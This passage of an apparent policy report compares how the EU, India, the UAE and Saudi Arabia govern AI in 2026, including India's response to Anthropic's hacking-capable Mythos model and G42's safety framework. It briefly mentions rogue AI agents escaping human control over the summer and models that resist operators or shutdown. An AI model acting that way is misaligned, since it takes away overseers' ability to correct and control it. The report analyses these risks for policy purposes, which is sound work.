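The Commission was more lenient about the rest of the Act. In November 2025 it proposed the AI part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to existing digital laws. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The main change postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months. These duties are central to the rights-based case because they protect people whom an AI system might wrongly reject for a job or identify as a suspect.

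A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and it would have been unfair to fine them for missing standards that did not exist. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the proposal through the European Parliament, calls this a stark, practical crisis in *Ireland's digital moment* (2026). He was not simply repeating the industry's case, since he also urged Ireland in the article to put citizens ahead of Big Tech.

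Yet the European Commission also promoted the changes as a way to keep the rules "innovation-friendly", which late standards don't explain. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accused the Commission of teaming up with the technology industry to deregulate. Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) was concerned specifically about changes to Article 77 of the Act, which lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about high-risk systems. IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note* warns that the Omnibus could let other authorities act as gatekeepers, so that these bodies would get the documents late or not at all.

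The deferral did not weaken the rules on systemic risk, which became enforceable on schedule. The EU therefore became stricter on frontier models in 2026, but job applicants had less protection that year than the original law would have given them.

### Dublin and the money for computing power

On 13 November EU leaders met in Dublin for their first strategic discussion devoted to AI. They heard from Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, about Europe's place in the industry and from Geoffrey Hinton about safety and jobs, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). A note prepared for the meeting listed computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models as areas where Europe relies on overseas suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026).

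The leaders' public statements were mostly about money. Von der Leyen expected to raise about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for developing AI models. She estimated that technological sovereignty as a whole would need at least €500 billion. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, but the leaders put off further discussion until February 2027.

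Most of the money had still only been promised. In 2025 von der Leyen had described massive investment in gigafactories, but Stanciuc notes in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026) that the plan had stalled by the time of the meeting. The Commission had so far done more to enforce its rules on frontier models than to build computing power for European models.

The Commission and some member states also seem to want different things. In September, von der Leyen argued that Europe could gain the most from frontier technology without developing it, a year after calling European AI essential to the continent's independence. Her argument is hard to reconcile with the lesson Europeans drew in June, that a country relying on someone else's model can lose access to it. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface warned that Europe still needed enough technical depth to keep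 its advantages. French President Emmanuel Macron, whose country is home to Mistral, wanted faster decisions and more computing power, capital and customers for European AI companies. He and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, arranged their own meeting of technology leaders for 2 December. France and Spain had also set up national bodies to evaluate or supervise AI, partly duplicating the AI Office.

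Competitiveness now seems to come before individual rights when the two conflict. The Omnibus shows this preference in law. The European Commission's review of its year, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), opens with Europe's independence, moves on to a competitive economy and reaches the protection of values about fifty pages later, though the order of topics in a brochure is weak evidence.

There is less conflict over frontier models, because American companies bear most of the cost of the rules. They would also bear most of the cost of the law von der Leyen proposed in September, which would keep children under 13 off social media and make platforms prove that they are safe. The high-risk duties would have cost European employers, banks and public authorities much more. Who bears the cost does not explain everything, since American sellers of hiring software also gain from the deferral and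 the standards really were late. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the Commission still proposes another postponement, it will no longer be able to use late standards as an excuse.

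## India: development, access and strategic autonomy

Indian officials want AI used across the country's developing economy and a say in the terms on which foreigners supply it. In April 2026 they moved within weeks to protect banks and payment systems from Claude Mythos Preview, a model they had not been able to test, but they were slower to accept that AI needed its own law.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, under Ashwini Vaishnaw, leads on AI policy, and its agency CERT-In handles cybersecurity incidents. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, supervises lenders.

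### The cost of going without AI

The case for putting development first begins with people who have no good alternative to AI. If a rural clinic has nobody who can read an X-ray, a program that misses one tumour in ten may be much better than nothing, even though it is a poor substitute for a radiologist. If a regulator keeps the program off the market until it is nearly perfect, some patients will almost certainly go undiagnosed in the meantime, which is a more certain harm than an AI takeover.

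Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) apply similar reasoning to the slowdown that American AI companies proposed in September. They think wider adoption and managing its consequences are the more immediate concern for India, because it is not yet advancing the state of the art. In August, the governor of the Reserve Bank of India, Sanjay Malhotra, urged lenders to speed up their spending on AI, according to Business Standard's *RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra urges lenders to accelerate AI spend* (2026). He also warned them about biased or opaque decisions, privacy and hacking.

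A second argument is that the leading countries could write safety rules that leave India dependent on foreign companies. If they required very expensive safety tests for training large models, American companies could afford the tests, but an Indian start-up might not be able to. India would then have to rent AI from the companies that had helped write the rules.

The first argument is stronger against rules for ordinary products than against rules for frontier models. The clinic could keep its X-ray program if Anthropic or OpenAI delayed their next model by a year. But the American export order of 12 June gives Indian officials a good reply. Washington meant the order as a security measure, and it cut off every Indian user of Anthropic's two newest models.

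### The guidelines and the New Delhi summit

India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry released in November 2025, favour development fairly openly. Their seven principles are adapted from a list that a Reserve Bank of India committee drew up for finance. The first two are trust and putting people first, the third is "Innovation over Restraint", and the seventh combines safety with resilience and sustainability. The order may not be a ranking, but the third principle gives a regulator who is unsure about a product a reason to allow it.

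A month later the government told the upper house of parliament that existing laws and sector regulators could deal with many AI risks, and that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. The government listed bias, discrimination, unfair results, exclusion and limited transparency as possible harms, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). An ordinary AI system that assesses people for loans or jobs can cause all of these harms.

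Officials showed the same priorities in February 2026, when India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first global AI summit held in a developing country. They chose people, planet and progress as its themes and set up seven working groups. One covered safe and trusted AI, and the others covered skills, inclusion, science, efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic and social development. At the first summit, in 2023, the British hosts had made safety the subject of the whole meeting.

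More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. They called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI but took on no binding duties. The accompanying initiatives included a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. Getting both rivals to sign was an achievement for India, since the Trump administration had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The administration probably found this declaration easier to sign because it required so little of the signatories.

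### Strategic autonomy and the nuclear treaty

Strategic autonomy is India's doctrine of not letting any bloc or single supplier constrain its choices. It grew out of non-alignment, India's refusal to join either side in the Cold War, and its most famous test was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and any other country that joined had to renounce nuclear weapons. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. In 1998, the year India held its second round of nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that December, described the arrangement as nuclear apartheid.

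The comparison with AI is easy to make because a few states already have the most capable systems and would benefit most from an agreement that froze the present position in the name of safety. In the June export order, American officials also decided who could be trusted with a technology, this time by nationality.

The comparison is an inference from India's past, and officials' statements about Mythos do little to confirm it. When the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, discussed the negotiations with Washington in July, he treated American export restrictions as an obstacle to overcome and did not mention the treaty or call the restrictions unjust. Kazim Rizvi, who founded the think tank The Dialogue, came closer when he called the exclusion of Indian industry from Anthropic's defensive programme "a security and sovereignty concern". But Rizvi is not an official, and he wanted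 India to seek admission to the programme rather than reject it.

India's dealings with nuclear suppliers after it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be a better guide to 2026 than the refusal itself. Supplier countries restricted nuclear exports after India's first test in 1974, so India developed its own reactors. In 2008 the same suppliers exempted India, which let it buy reactors and fuel without signing the treaty. Indian officials had objected to the treaty's terms but still wanted the reactors and fuel its members sold. They approached Mythos in much the same way, asking for access while planning in case someone withdrew it.

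### From the April meeting to access in November

No Indian bank, company or government agency was among the first users of Mythos. By 17 April, the payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs were pressing Anthropic to let them test it on their own systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met Vaishnaw, the heads of banks and officials from the RBI and CERT-In. She called the threat "unprecedented" and admitted that little was known about Mythos, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026). She asked the banks' industry association to set up a way of responding to attacks. Officials also wanted banks and security agencies to share warnings in real time, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers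 Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* (2026), although they considered existing banking systems secure for now.

The worry was reasonable given the scale of India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a public system for instant payments that handles more than 18 billion transactions a month. Rizvi feared that a model like Mythos could combine several minor flaws across UPI, the Aadhaar identity system and the networks connected to them. A payments executive was less worried and pointed out that only approved institutions can connect to UPI, which limits an attacker's ways in.

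On 26 April CERT-In told organisations to assume that attackers could exploit any newly disclosed flaw within hours, and to install critical patches within 24 hours. Banks may find this hard because they have to keep their systems running, and a hurried patch can cause an outage.

In May officials began testing the software. Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among the companies checking sensitive financial and government applications in a secure environment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys wanted to prepare fixes for Finacle, its widely used banking software. CERT-In, which did not have Mythos, later set up a "war room" where its staff used other AI models to find and fix flaws. Krishnan called this a dry run for when Mythos arrived. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports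 an estimate that the substitute models have 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities.

That figure is plausible, though its basis is unclear. In the British test of a simulated attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed on average about 73% as many steps as Mythos. But the most important difference was that Mythos sometimes finished the attack, while Opus never did. CERT-In could probably use the substitutes to find many of the same flaws, but not to learn how an attacker with Mythos could exploit them.

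*Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reports that the RBI gave banks until the end of June to assess their weaknesses, including through AI-led tests, and to have their boards approve the assessment. It also lists India among the more than 15 countries to which Anthropic had extended Mythos, although a payments company was still waiting for approval. According to *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026), Indian agencies briefly used Anthropic's latest models until the American restrictions stopped them. If these were the models that Anthropic released on 9 June, the agencies had them for three days at most.

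CERT-In continued its defensive work over the summer. The junior minister Jitin Prasada told parliament that it ran ten exercises on AI-driven attacks in June and July for 1,470 people from 345 organisations, according to Webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). CERT-In gained access to Mythos in early November, almost seven months after the announcement, and by then OpenAI had models that were at least as good at hacking. Ministry sources quoted in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) promised to go slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

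### Hosting in India and the reported ban on banks

While they waited, officials also pressed Anthropic to run its models on computers in India. They argued that banks, telecoms companies and critical infrastructure could not rely on systems under foreign jurisdiction, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026). OpenAI already let customers store their data in India, but this did not satisfy officials because the data was still processed overseas.

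By August they had part of what they wanted, as Claude was running in India on capacity that Anthropic rented from Amazon, according to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. Local hosting keeps sensitive data in the country, but it would not have helped in June, when the American order covered foreign users wherever they and the computers were. Only a model that India controls, or an open-weight model it has already downloaded, is safe from such an order. The government seems to have understood this, because after the June cut-off it began work on AI infrastructure under domestic control, as Kumar (2026) reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

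Regulation Asia's report *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* describes a much harsher policy. If the headline is accurate, India barred its banks from using a tool its officials were trying to get. A ban is conceivable, since a bank that uses a foreign-hosted model to examine its own code shows a foreign company where its weaknesses are.

Most of the other evidence makes a general ban on Anthropic's products unlikely. The RBI had ordered banks to test themselves with AI. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Anthropic's head in India told a Mumbai audience in September that the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, was building its AI platform on Claude. Webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026) reports that in July the government's fact-checkers called "fake" a similar claim, that ministries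 could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. But that denial did not cover banks, and a bank could be free to use Claude and still be barred from Mythos. The ban is best treated as unconfirmed until the RBI publishes such an order or a named official confirms it.

The payments corporation's choice of Claude is in tension with strategic autonomy. In the same month, RBI deputy governor Rohit Jain warned that reliance on a few cloud and AI providers could spread a disruption from one financial institution to others (Business Standard, *Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks*, 2026). Indian institutions apparently wanted the best model available now, even if using it made the country more dependent on the supplier.

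### What Indian officials have said about control

At the February summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. He said that people should give AI an open sky while keeping the command in their own hands. He was saying who ought to be in charge, not estimating how likely people are to lose control. His comparison does not cover AI that resists human control, because a navigation system cannot resist its driver.

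Vaishnaw spoke about AI risk several times after the American warnings in September. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month and called safety "the most important point". His main example was deepfakes, which he said lure people into believing and doing the wrong things, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He expected industry to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. A week later he warned of global turbulence from AI disruption and high debt in rich countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Vaishnaw Warns Of Global Turbulence From AI Disruptions, Financial Risks* (2026).

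On 23 October he went further, saying that AI's risks now justified a law, which reversed the position of the previous December. He also said that human oversight should cover both AI systems and how people use them. Such oversight could address loss of control, but it could equally mean a bank employee checking a program's loan decisions. He called on the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating AI. If he counted India among them, he was asking for India to help make the rules, a different demand from the one it made over the nuclear treaty.

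The ministry was already preparing a law in early July, so the September warnings cannot have prompted that work. At that stage, officials wanted the law to give legal powers to a new command centre for AI-related cyber threats. The warnings may have broadened its scope, but Vaishnaw did not explain his change of position. In November, ministry sources still preferred to let regulators in high-risk sectors act first, since tight rules from the ministry would affect everyone.

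On 6 December, when the consultation paper was nearly a month overdue, the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The article links the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption, so a cyber danger may again have had the most influence.

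Some Indian experts have been more direct about AI agents that escape human control. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, blame the summer's rogue agents on unchecked training runs and want independent checks and rules for tiered access. Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted India's guidelines, so officials presumably know his views, but he was writing in a personal capacity. An expert interviewed by Warrier (2026), in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, was more sceptical of talk about extinction, arguing that people must make a long series of decisions before an AI system can act on the physical world.

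### Limited testing or a national outlook?

A critic could say that all this reflects what India can test. Its AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and other partners rather than a single large laboratory like Britain's. CERT-In's specialists look for flaws in software. A government with such institutions will notice hacking first, whatever its culture, and may have little to say about whether a model would resist being shut down.

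This has some merit, but it does not fit the events of April. Sitharaman acted when India had no access to Mythos and, by her own account, knew little about it. She and her colleagues were willing to rely on other people's evidence when the danger was concrete enough. The published evidence on hacking was also much better than the evidence on loss of control, so they had reason to take hacking more seriously regardless of any national preference. Even without Mythos, Indian researchers could have studied how open-weight models behave when someone tries to shut them down.

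The condition for contributing to safety suggests another explanation, which doesn't depend on ignorance or a distinctive culture. Repairing the software of India's banks might remove half of the risk to them, while restraining India's own AI developers might remove only 1% of the risk that someone loses control of a frontier model. With the same invented figures for probability and loss as before, the repairs are worth up to 5 and the restraint is worth 0.1. Indian officials could therefore consider the two dangers equally likely and equally harmful, and still spend money only on the banks.

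## The Gulf states: economic diversification and access to advanced AI

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and ample capital, and their officials want to use both to sell computing power abroad as oil becomes less valuable. A worldwide slowdown in AI development or an American decision to stop supplying chips or models would hurt the industry they are building. Officials in both countries accept that AI carries risks, but they have spoken mostly about who will own it and who might lack access to it.

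### Computing power as a replacement for oil

Oil producers cannot count on lasting demand for their oil, but they can use cheap energy to run data centres and sell the computing power to foreign customers. In October 2026 Peng Xiao, head of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, spoke of the UAE becoming an exporter of intelligence rather than energy, as Abigael reports in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026).

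In a speech on 8 May, published as *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said energy made up less than a quarter of the UAE's GDP. He said the country had left OPEC, the oil producers' group, after nearly 60 years "because that era is over". A joint UAE-US data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts was under construction. He said American technology could serve roughly half the world's population from Abu Dhabi.

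According to MEA Tech Watch's *'AI race is on'*, Khalid Al-Falih made a similar case as Saudi investment minister at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. He called AI the transformation of this century and said data centres, helped by low-cost power, were a way to diversify the economy. He also predicted that AI would soon become a commodity that no country or company could monopolise.

That prediction is awkward for the plan, because sellers of a commodity compete on price. Saudi Arabia grew rich by pumping oil more cheaply than almost anyone else, but cheap electricity gives the Gulf less of an advantage in AI because it is a fairly small part of the cost. In an invented but plausible example, an advanced chip and its share of the building cost $40,000 and last five years, or $8,000 a year. If the chip draws 2 kilowatts, it uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year, and power that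 is five cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour saves about $880, or around 11% of the yearly cost of the equipment. That saving would help, but it matters less than access to the chips, which the US government controls.

### The lesson of the printing press

Emirati officials also use history to argue against overregulating AI. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI since 2017, told a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023 that the Middle East had once made a ruinous mistake: "We overregulated a technology, which was the printing press." The business school IMD quotes him as saying, "Today we are still paying the price." *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) quotes his account of three objections put to the Ottoman sultan: calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars expected people to print fake Qurans, and advisers wanted to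 see what the press did to other societies first. By his account, the region then banned printing for 200 years.

Each objection has a counterpart in today's arguments about job losses, misinformation and precaution. The story illustrates a serious argument that when a government blocks a technology, the harm it was trying to prevent is easier to see than the books, schools and industries that never come into being.

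Historians have found little evidence for the ban, however. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz concluded that the story was a rumour that began in early modern Europe, and that nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it and twentieth-century historians made it respectable. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that European scholars wanted to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the supposed bans of 1485 and 1515 unfounded, and notes that Ottoman markets sold books in Arabic type that Europeans had printed. The two sultans' decrees on printing that survive are evidence against a ban. One, from 1588, protected European booksellers who sold Arabic books, and the other, from 1727, authorised Ibrahim Müteferrika to open a press in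 Istanbul.

Istanbul's presses produced roughly 13,000 copies between 1727, when permission was granted, and 1800, or fewer than 200 a year. This is hard to explain if a ban was the main obstacle. Some economists still describe Ottoman restrictions on printing as unusually broad and long-lasting, but permission alone did not create a printing industry, so Al Olama's example is poor evidence that overregulation held the region back.

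The printing press story is false, but it can still influence the people who believe it. Johnston suggested looking for strategic culture in this kind of historical analogy, and a belief that the region fell behind by refusing a technology would make any proposal to slow AI seem like a repeat of that mistake. But six months before Al Olama used the printing press analogy, he had compared AI to enriched uranium.

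### From uranium to "tyrannical" AI

In May 2023 Al Olama called for a global coalition to police AI. He said that the world finds out when a country enriches uranium to weapons grade, and that AI needed "the same level of rigour". Warner's *UAE calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence* also reports that he thought national rules were insufficient because the UAE would suffer if AI went wrong in China, the United States or Britain, even if its own safeguards were the best on Earth. His argument implies that r, the share of the risk his own country could remove in the condition for contributing to safety, was very small.

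Within a few years he had become more doubtful about controlling the technology itself. "You cannot govern AI," he said at an event described in Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*. He proposed governing its uses instead, though he still wanted countries to reach a consensus faster than they had on climate change. By April 2025 he was describing the UAE's approach as acceleration, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*.

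At the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, the UAE's AI minister warned that AI could become tyrannical unless it was open to "the many ... not just the few", according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. He meant people and institutions hoarding AI, not machines seizing power. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* gives the same interpretation. The minister proposed spreading computing infrastructure around the world and creating independent judicial bodies that could act across borders.

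He spoke days after Washington lifted the export controls that had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. He doesn't mention the controls in either account of the speech, so any link is a guess. His remedies also suit the UAE, which is building some of the infrastructure he wants to spread. They address inequality between countries, but someone living under an unelected government might worry first about what that government could do with AI at home.

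Al-Falih's remarks in Davos are harder to classify as a view about risk. He drew a commercial conclusion, that AI's power lies in accessibility and that Saudi Arabia should keep its choice of suppliers open. An official could also find the same prospect frightening, because if AI does become a commodity, any dangerous ability will become cheap and widely available too, and restraining a few American companies will not contain it for long.

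### Replies to the September warnings

Two senior Emiratis rejected Amodei's proposal within a month. At the opening of an AI fair in Abu Dhabi on 6 October, Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, dismissed talk of a slowdown and said that everyone was going ahead at full speed (Peljto, *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju*, 2026). His claim about speed was a prediction of other people's behaviour, and it could be correct however dangerous AI is. Al Bannai had been milder in May 2025, when he said that AI posed a "challenging dilemma" for governments trying to balance ethics against innovation (Cabral, *Governments urged to keep up with new tech*, 2025).

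Al Olama's reply two days later went further. In an interview with CNBC, summarised by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026), he described the UAE as cautiously optimistic and said it would not slow down or ask companies to stop. Asked about recent leaks and breaches at AI laboratories, he said people greatly exaggerated what the systems could do. He accepted that there were risks but ruled out doomsday scenarios. He also objected to the word "laboratories" because it makes profit-seeking companies sound like public-spirited institutions, and he wanted the debate to focus on holding them accountable.

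The point about accountability is good regardless of his view of the danger. The claim that the danger is exaggerated is weak for hacking, given the British results on Mythos in April, but easier to defend for loss of control, where the evidence was still limited.

He did not dismiss every catastrophe. *'Minimise catastrophes'* (Christou, 2026) reports that on 14 October he urged the major powers to agree on rules for AI in weapons. In 2023 he had similarly wanted an international agreement about a danger that the UAE could not reduce by itself. He has also been consistent on domestic policy, and was already warning against overregulation in November 2023. His tone about AI in general has changed much more. Between 2023 and 2026 the evidence of dangerous capabilities grew while his public concern seemed to shrink, the opposite of what we would expect if his concern depended only on the evidence.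 Over the same period the UAE committed itself to an industry that a slowdown would damage.

The newspaper The National took a position between these views in its 18 September editorial, *It's time to end the hyperbole about AI* (2026). The editorial, which was not a government statement, recommended testing, regulating risks and keeping humans in charge.

Saudi Arabia was hosting a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in the week of the American debate. On 15 September it issued a joint statement with UNESCO and ICAIRE, a Saudi-based research centre, calling for stronger international cooperation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). The organisers must have planned the meeting well before Amodei spoke, so the statement is not a reply to him.

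### G42's safety framework

The most detailed Emirati document on frontier risk is the Frontier AI Safety Framework, which the company G42 published in February 2025. G42 was among the developers that had signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, and the French non-profit SaferAI helped to write the framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve such policies, alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

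The framework depends on capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. G42 tests its models for two dangerous abilities, helping to develop biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. It then chooses safeguards from two scales, one against misuse and the other against theft.

| Level | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against theft |
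|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections | Few; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring and filtering of prompts | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Adversarial testing and gradual release | Encryption, and access that needs several people's approval |
| 4 | Maximum protections | Maximum protections |

Autonomous operation and advanced manipulation appear only as possible future additions, so a model that resisted its operators would not cross a threshold unless it was also good at biology or hacking. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, already requires signatories to assess loss of control.

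G42 mostly enforces the framework itself. According to the company's announcement, the board that oversees the framework consists of four G42 executives, although G42 also promised annual external reviews and a transparency report. The company is also close to the state, since its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser.

The framework could also help G42 to win American trust. US officials worry that advanced technology in the Gulf might leak to China, and the framework's scale of protections against theft addresses that worry. But G42 would have little need for thresholds for biological weapons if it only wanted chips, and the framework covers the company's own models, while export licences cover American hardware. Al Otaiba credited a different arrangement, the Regulated Technology Environment, with securing American technology under "active oversight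 by both governments". The framework therefore probably serves both safety and reputation, while G42 relies mainly on the Regulated Technology Environment to get exports approved.

### American chips, Chinese trade and the 2026 war

Saudi Arabia and the UAE differ most openly over how far to rely on the United States. "We are not hedging," the UAE's Al Otaiba said in May. Saudi Arabia's Al-Falih had said in January that nobody knew who would lead in four or five years and that "optionality is very important". MEA Tech Watch reports that Saudi Arabia, though aligned with Washington, has also backed Chinese, Korean and Japanese companies. China is the kingdom's largest trading partner, which gives it another reason not to commit to the United States alone. The UAE also trades heavily with China, but G42 began phasing out Chinese hardware in 2023 under American pressure.

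So far, hedging does not seem to have harmed Saudi Arabia much. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips for the UAE, as Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Accelerates AI Strategy with Major Economic Ramifications* reports, and it approved the same number for the Saudi company Humain.

The UAE will need far more than 35,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, that many draw 70 megawatts, about a third of the campus's first 200-megawatt stage and just over 1% of the planned 5 gigawatts. Filling the campus would take about 70 approvals of that size, although American companies may bring in some of the chips under their own licences. Emirati officials therefore have a strong reason not to quarrel with the White House. Their October statements came three weeks after Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, but a slowdown would have hurt them regardless of his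 view.

Five weeks after Al Otaiba's speech, the June export order showed how quickly Washington could cut foreigners off. Open-weight models would give a government that hosts its own chips some protection, but Washington could still refuse the next shipment of chips. A primer from the Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, describes computing power as a form of geopolitical leverage and argues that Gulf data centres running on American chips would extend US influence into South Asia and parts of Africa. According to the primer, the Gulf states could also pursue their plans through Beijing, though that route would be more complicated.

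The 2026 war in the region brought a more immediate danger. Al Otaiba said in May that the UAE was reviewing its data centres, energy facilities and logistics hubs, and would "close the gaps that were exposed". Moving from oil into computing still leaves a state's wealth in large, fixed sites within range of its enemies. Saudi Arabia hopes to host "data embassies", where foreign governments keep records on Saudi soil under their own law. It published a draft law for them in April 2025. Those governments would have to trust the safety of the buildings as well as the law.

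Officials who have just lived through attacks on their region might well take missiles and autonomous weapons more seriously than an AI that escapes human control. That would fit with Al Olama calling for rules on weapons in October, a week after he ruled out AI doom. But he compared AI to nuclear material three years before the war, so the war cannot be the whole reason.

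## Do governments disagree about the danger or about what they will contribute?

In the autumn of 2026, Ursula von der Leyen offered to help AI companies slow down, while Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, dismissed the idea. They may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or they may agree and still reach different conclusions, because a slowdown would damage an industry that the UAE is building but would do the EU little harm.

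If governments disagree about the danger, clearer evidence should bring them together. The commentator Noah Smith (2026) takes roughly this view in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* and wants to make China "properly scared". If governments mostly agree about the danger and are arguing over what each should contribute to reducing it, frightening them further will achieve little, and they will have to negotiate those contributions instead. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears Americans argue that the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. People can believe every step of this argument and still contribute nothing to reducing the danger.

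### Four shared concerns

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, makes the main case that governments agree. The launch announcement, ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), names the United States, China, the EU, India and the UAE, but not Saudi Arabia, among the governments adopting complementary approaches to the worst risks. The four shared concerns are hacking, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of information, and loss of control.

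*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article first published by Forbes and reprinted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), summarises the evidence. Its summary matches official documents much better for some governments than for others.

The EU fits best, because its Code of Practice names almost exactly these four dangers. China fits fairly well, because its AI Safety Governance Framework and Chen Yixin's September list of risks together cover all four, though the framework is only guidance.

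The United States is a poor fit for the claim that governments share the four concerns. Trump's June order applies only to models that are good at hacking, and his security memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable only when the government itself uses them. GCSP relies partly on a draft bill in Congress and on state laws, such as California's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents. The bill and laws are good evidence that many American legislators share the concerns, but poor evidence of the views of the administration, which speaks for the country abroad.

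The evidence for the UAE is the safety framework of the company G42, which so far sets thresholds only for biological weapons and hacking. Indian officials have acted on hacking and voiced concern about deepfakes, but have said little about AI that resists its operators. Hacking is therefore the only concern that is prominent everywhere. GCSP's report lists all four risks under the heading of risks "nobody disputes", but Trump disputed loss of control ten weeks after its launch.

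A shared list also leaves out how likely each danger is. Two governments can both list loss of control even if officials in one put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and officials in the other at 1 in 10. And the lists may be similar because their writers read the same reports. Tanner and colleagues describe a July meeting where AI policy experts saw growing agreement on risks and attributed it partly to the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. If so, governments share a vocabulary, which is useful for negotiating but is weak evidence that they agree on how likely the dangers are.

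### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The Strategic Foresight Group also finds that governments are starting to agree on which models need special attention. It proposes a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ calculations used in training. GCSP cites three examples near the lower figure: South Korea's AI law, a tier for advanced systems in China's framework, and the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two members of Congress.

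Of these, only the Chinese tier comes from an official document of a government compared here. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. That threshold is a tenth of the proposed one, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European rules but not the others. The Trump administration's order relies on classified hacking tests instead of a compute threshold.

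Even if governments agreed on a training compute threshold, that would be little evidence of how worried they are, because regulators choose thresholds partly to cover a manageable number of companies. An official who thinks catastrophe very unlikely might accept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because so few developers would have to do anything.

### Capacity-building before safety

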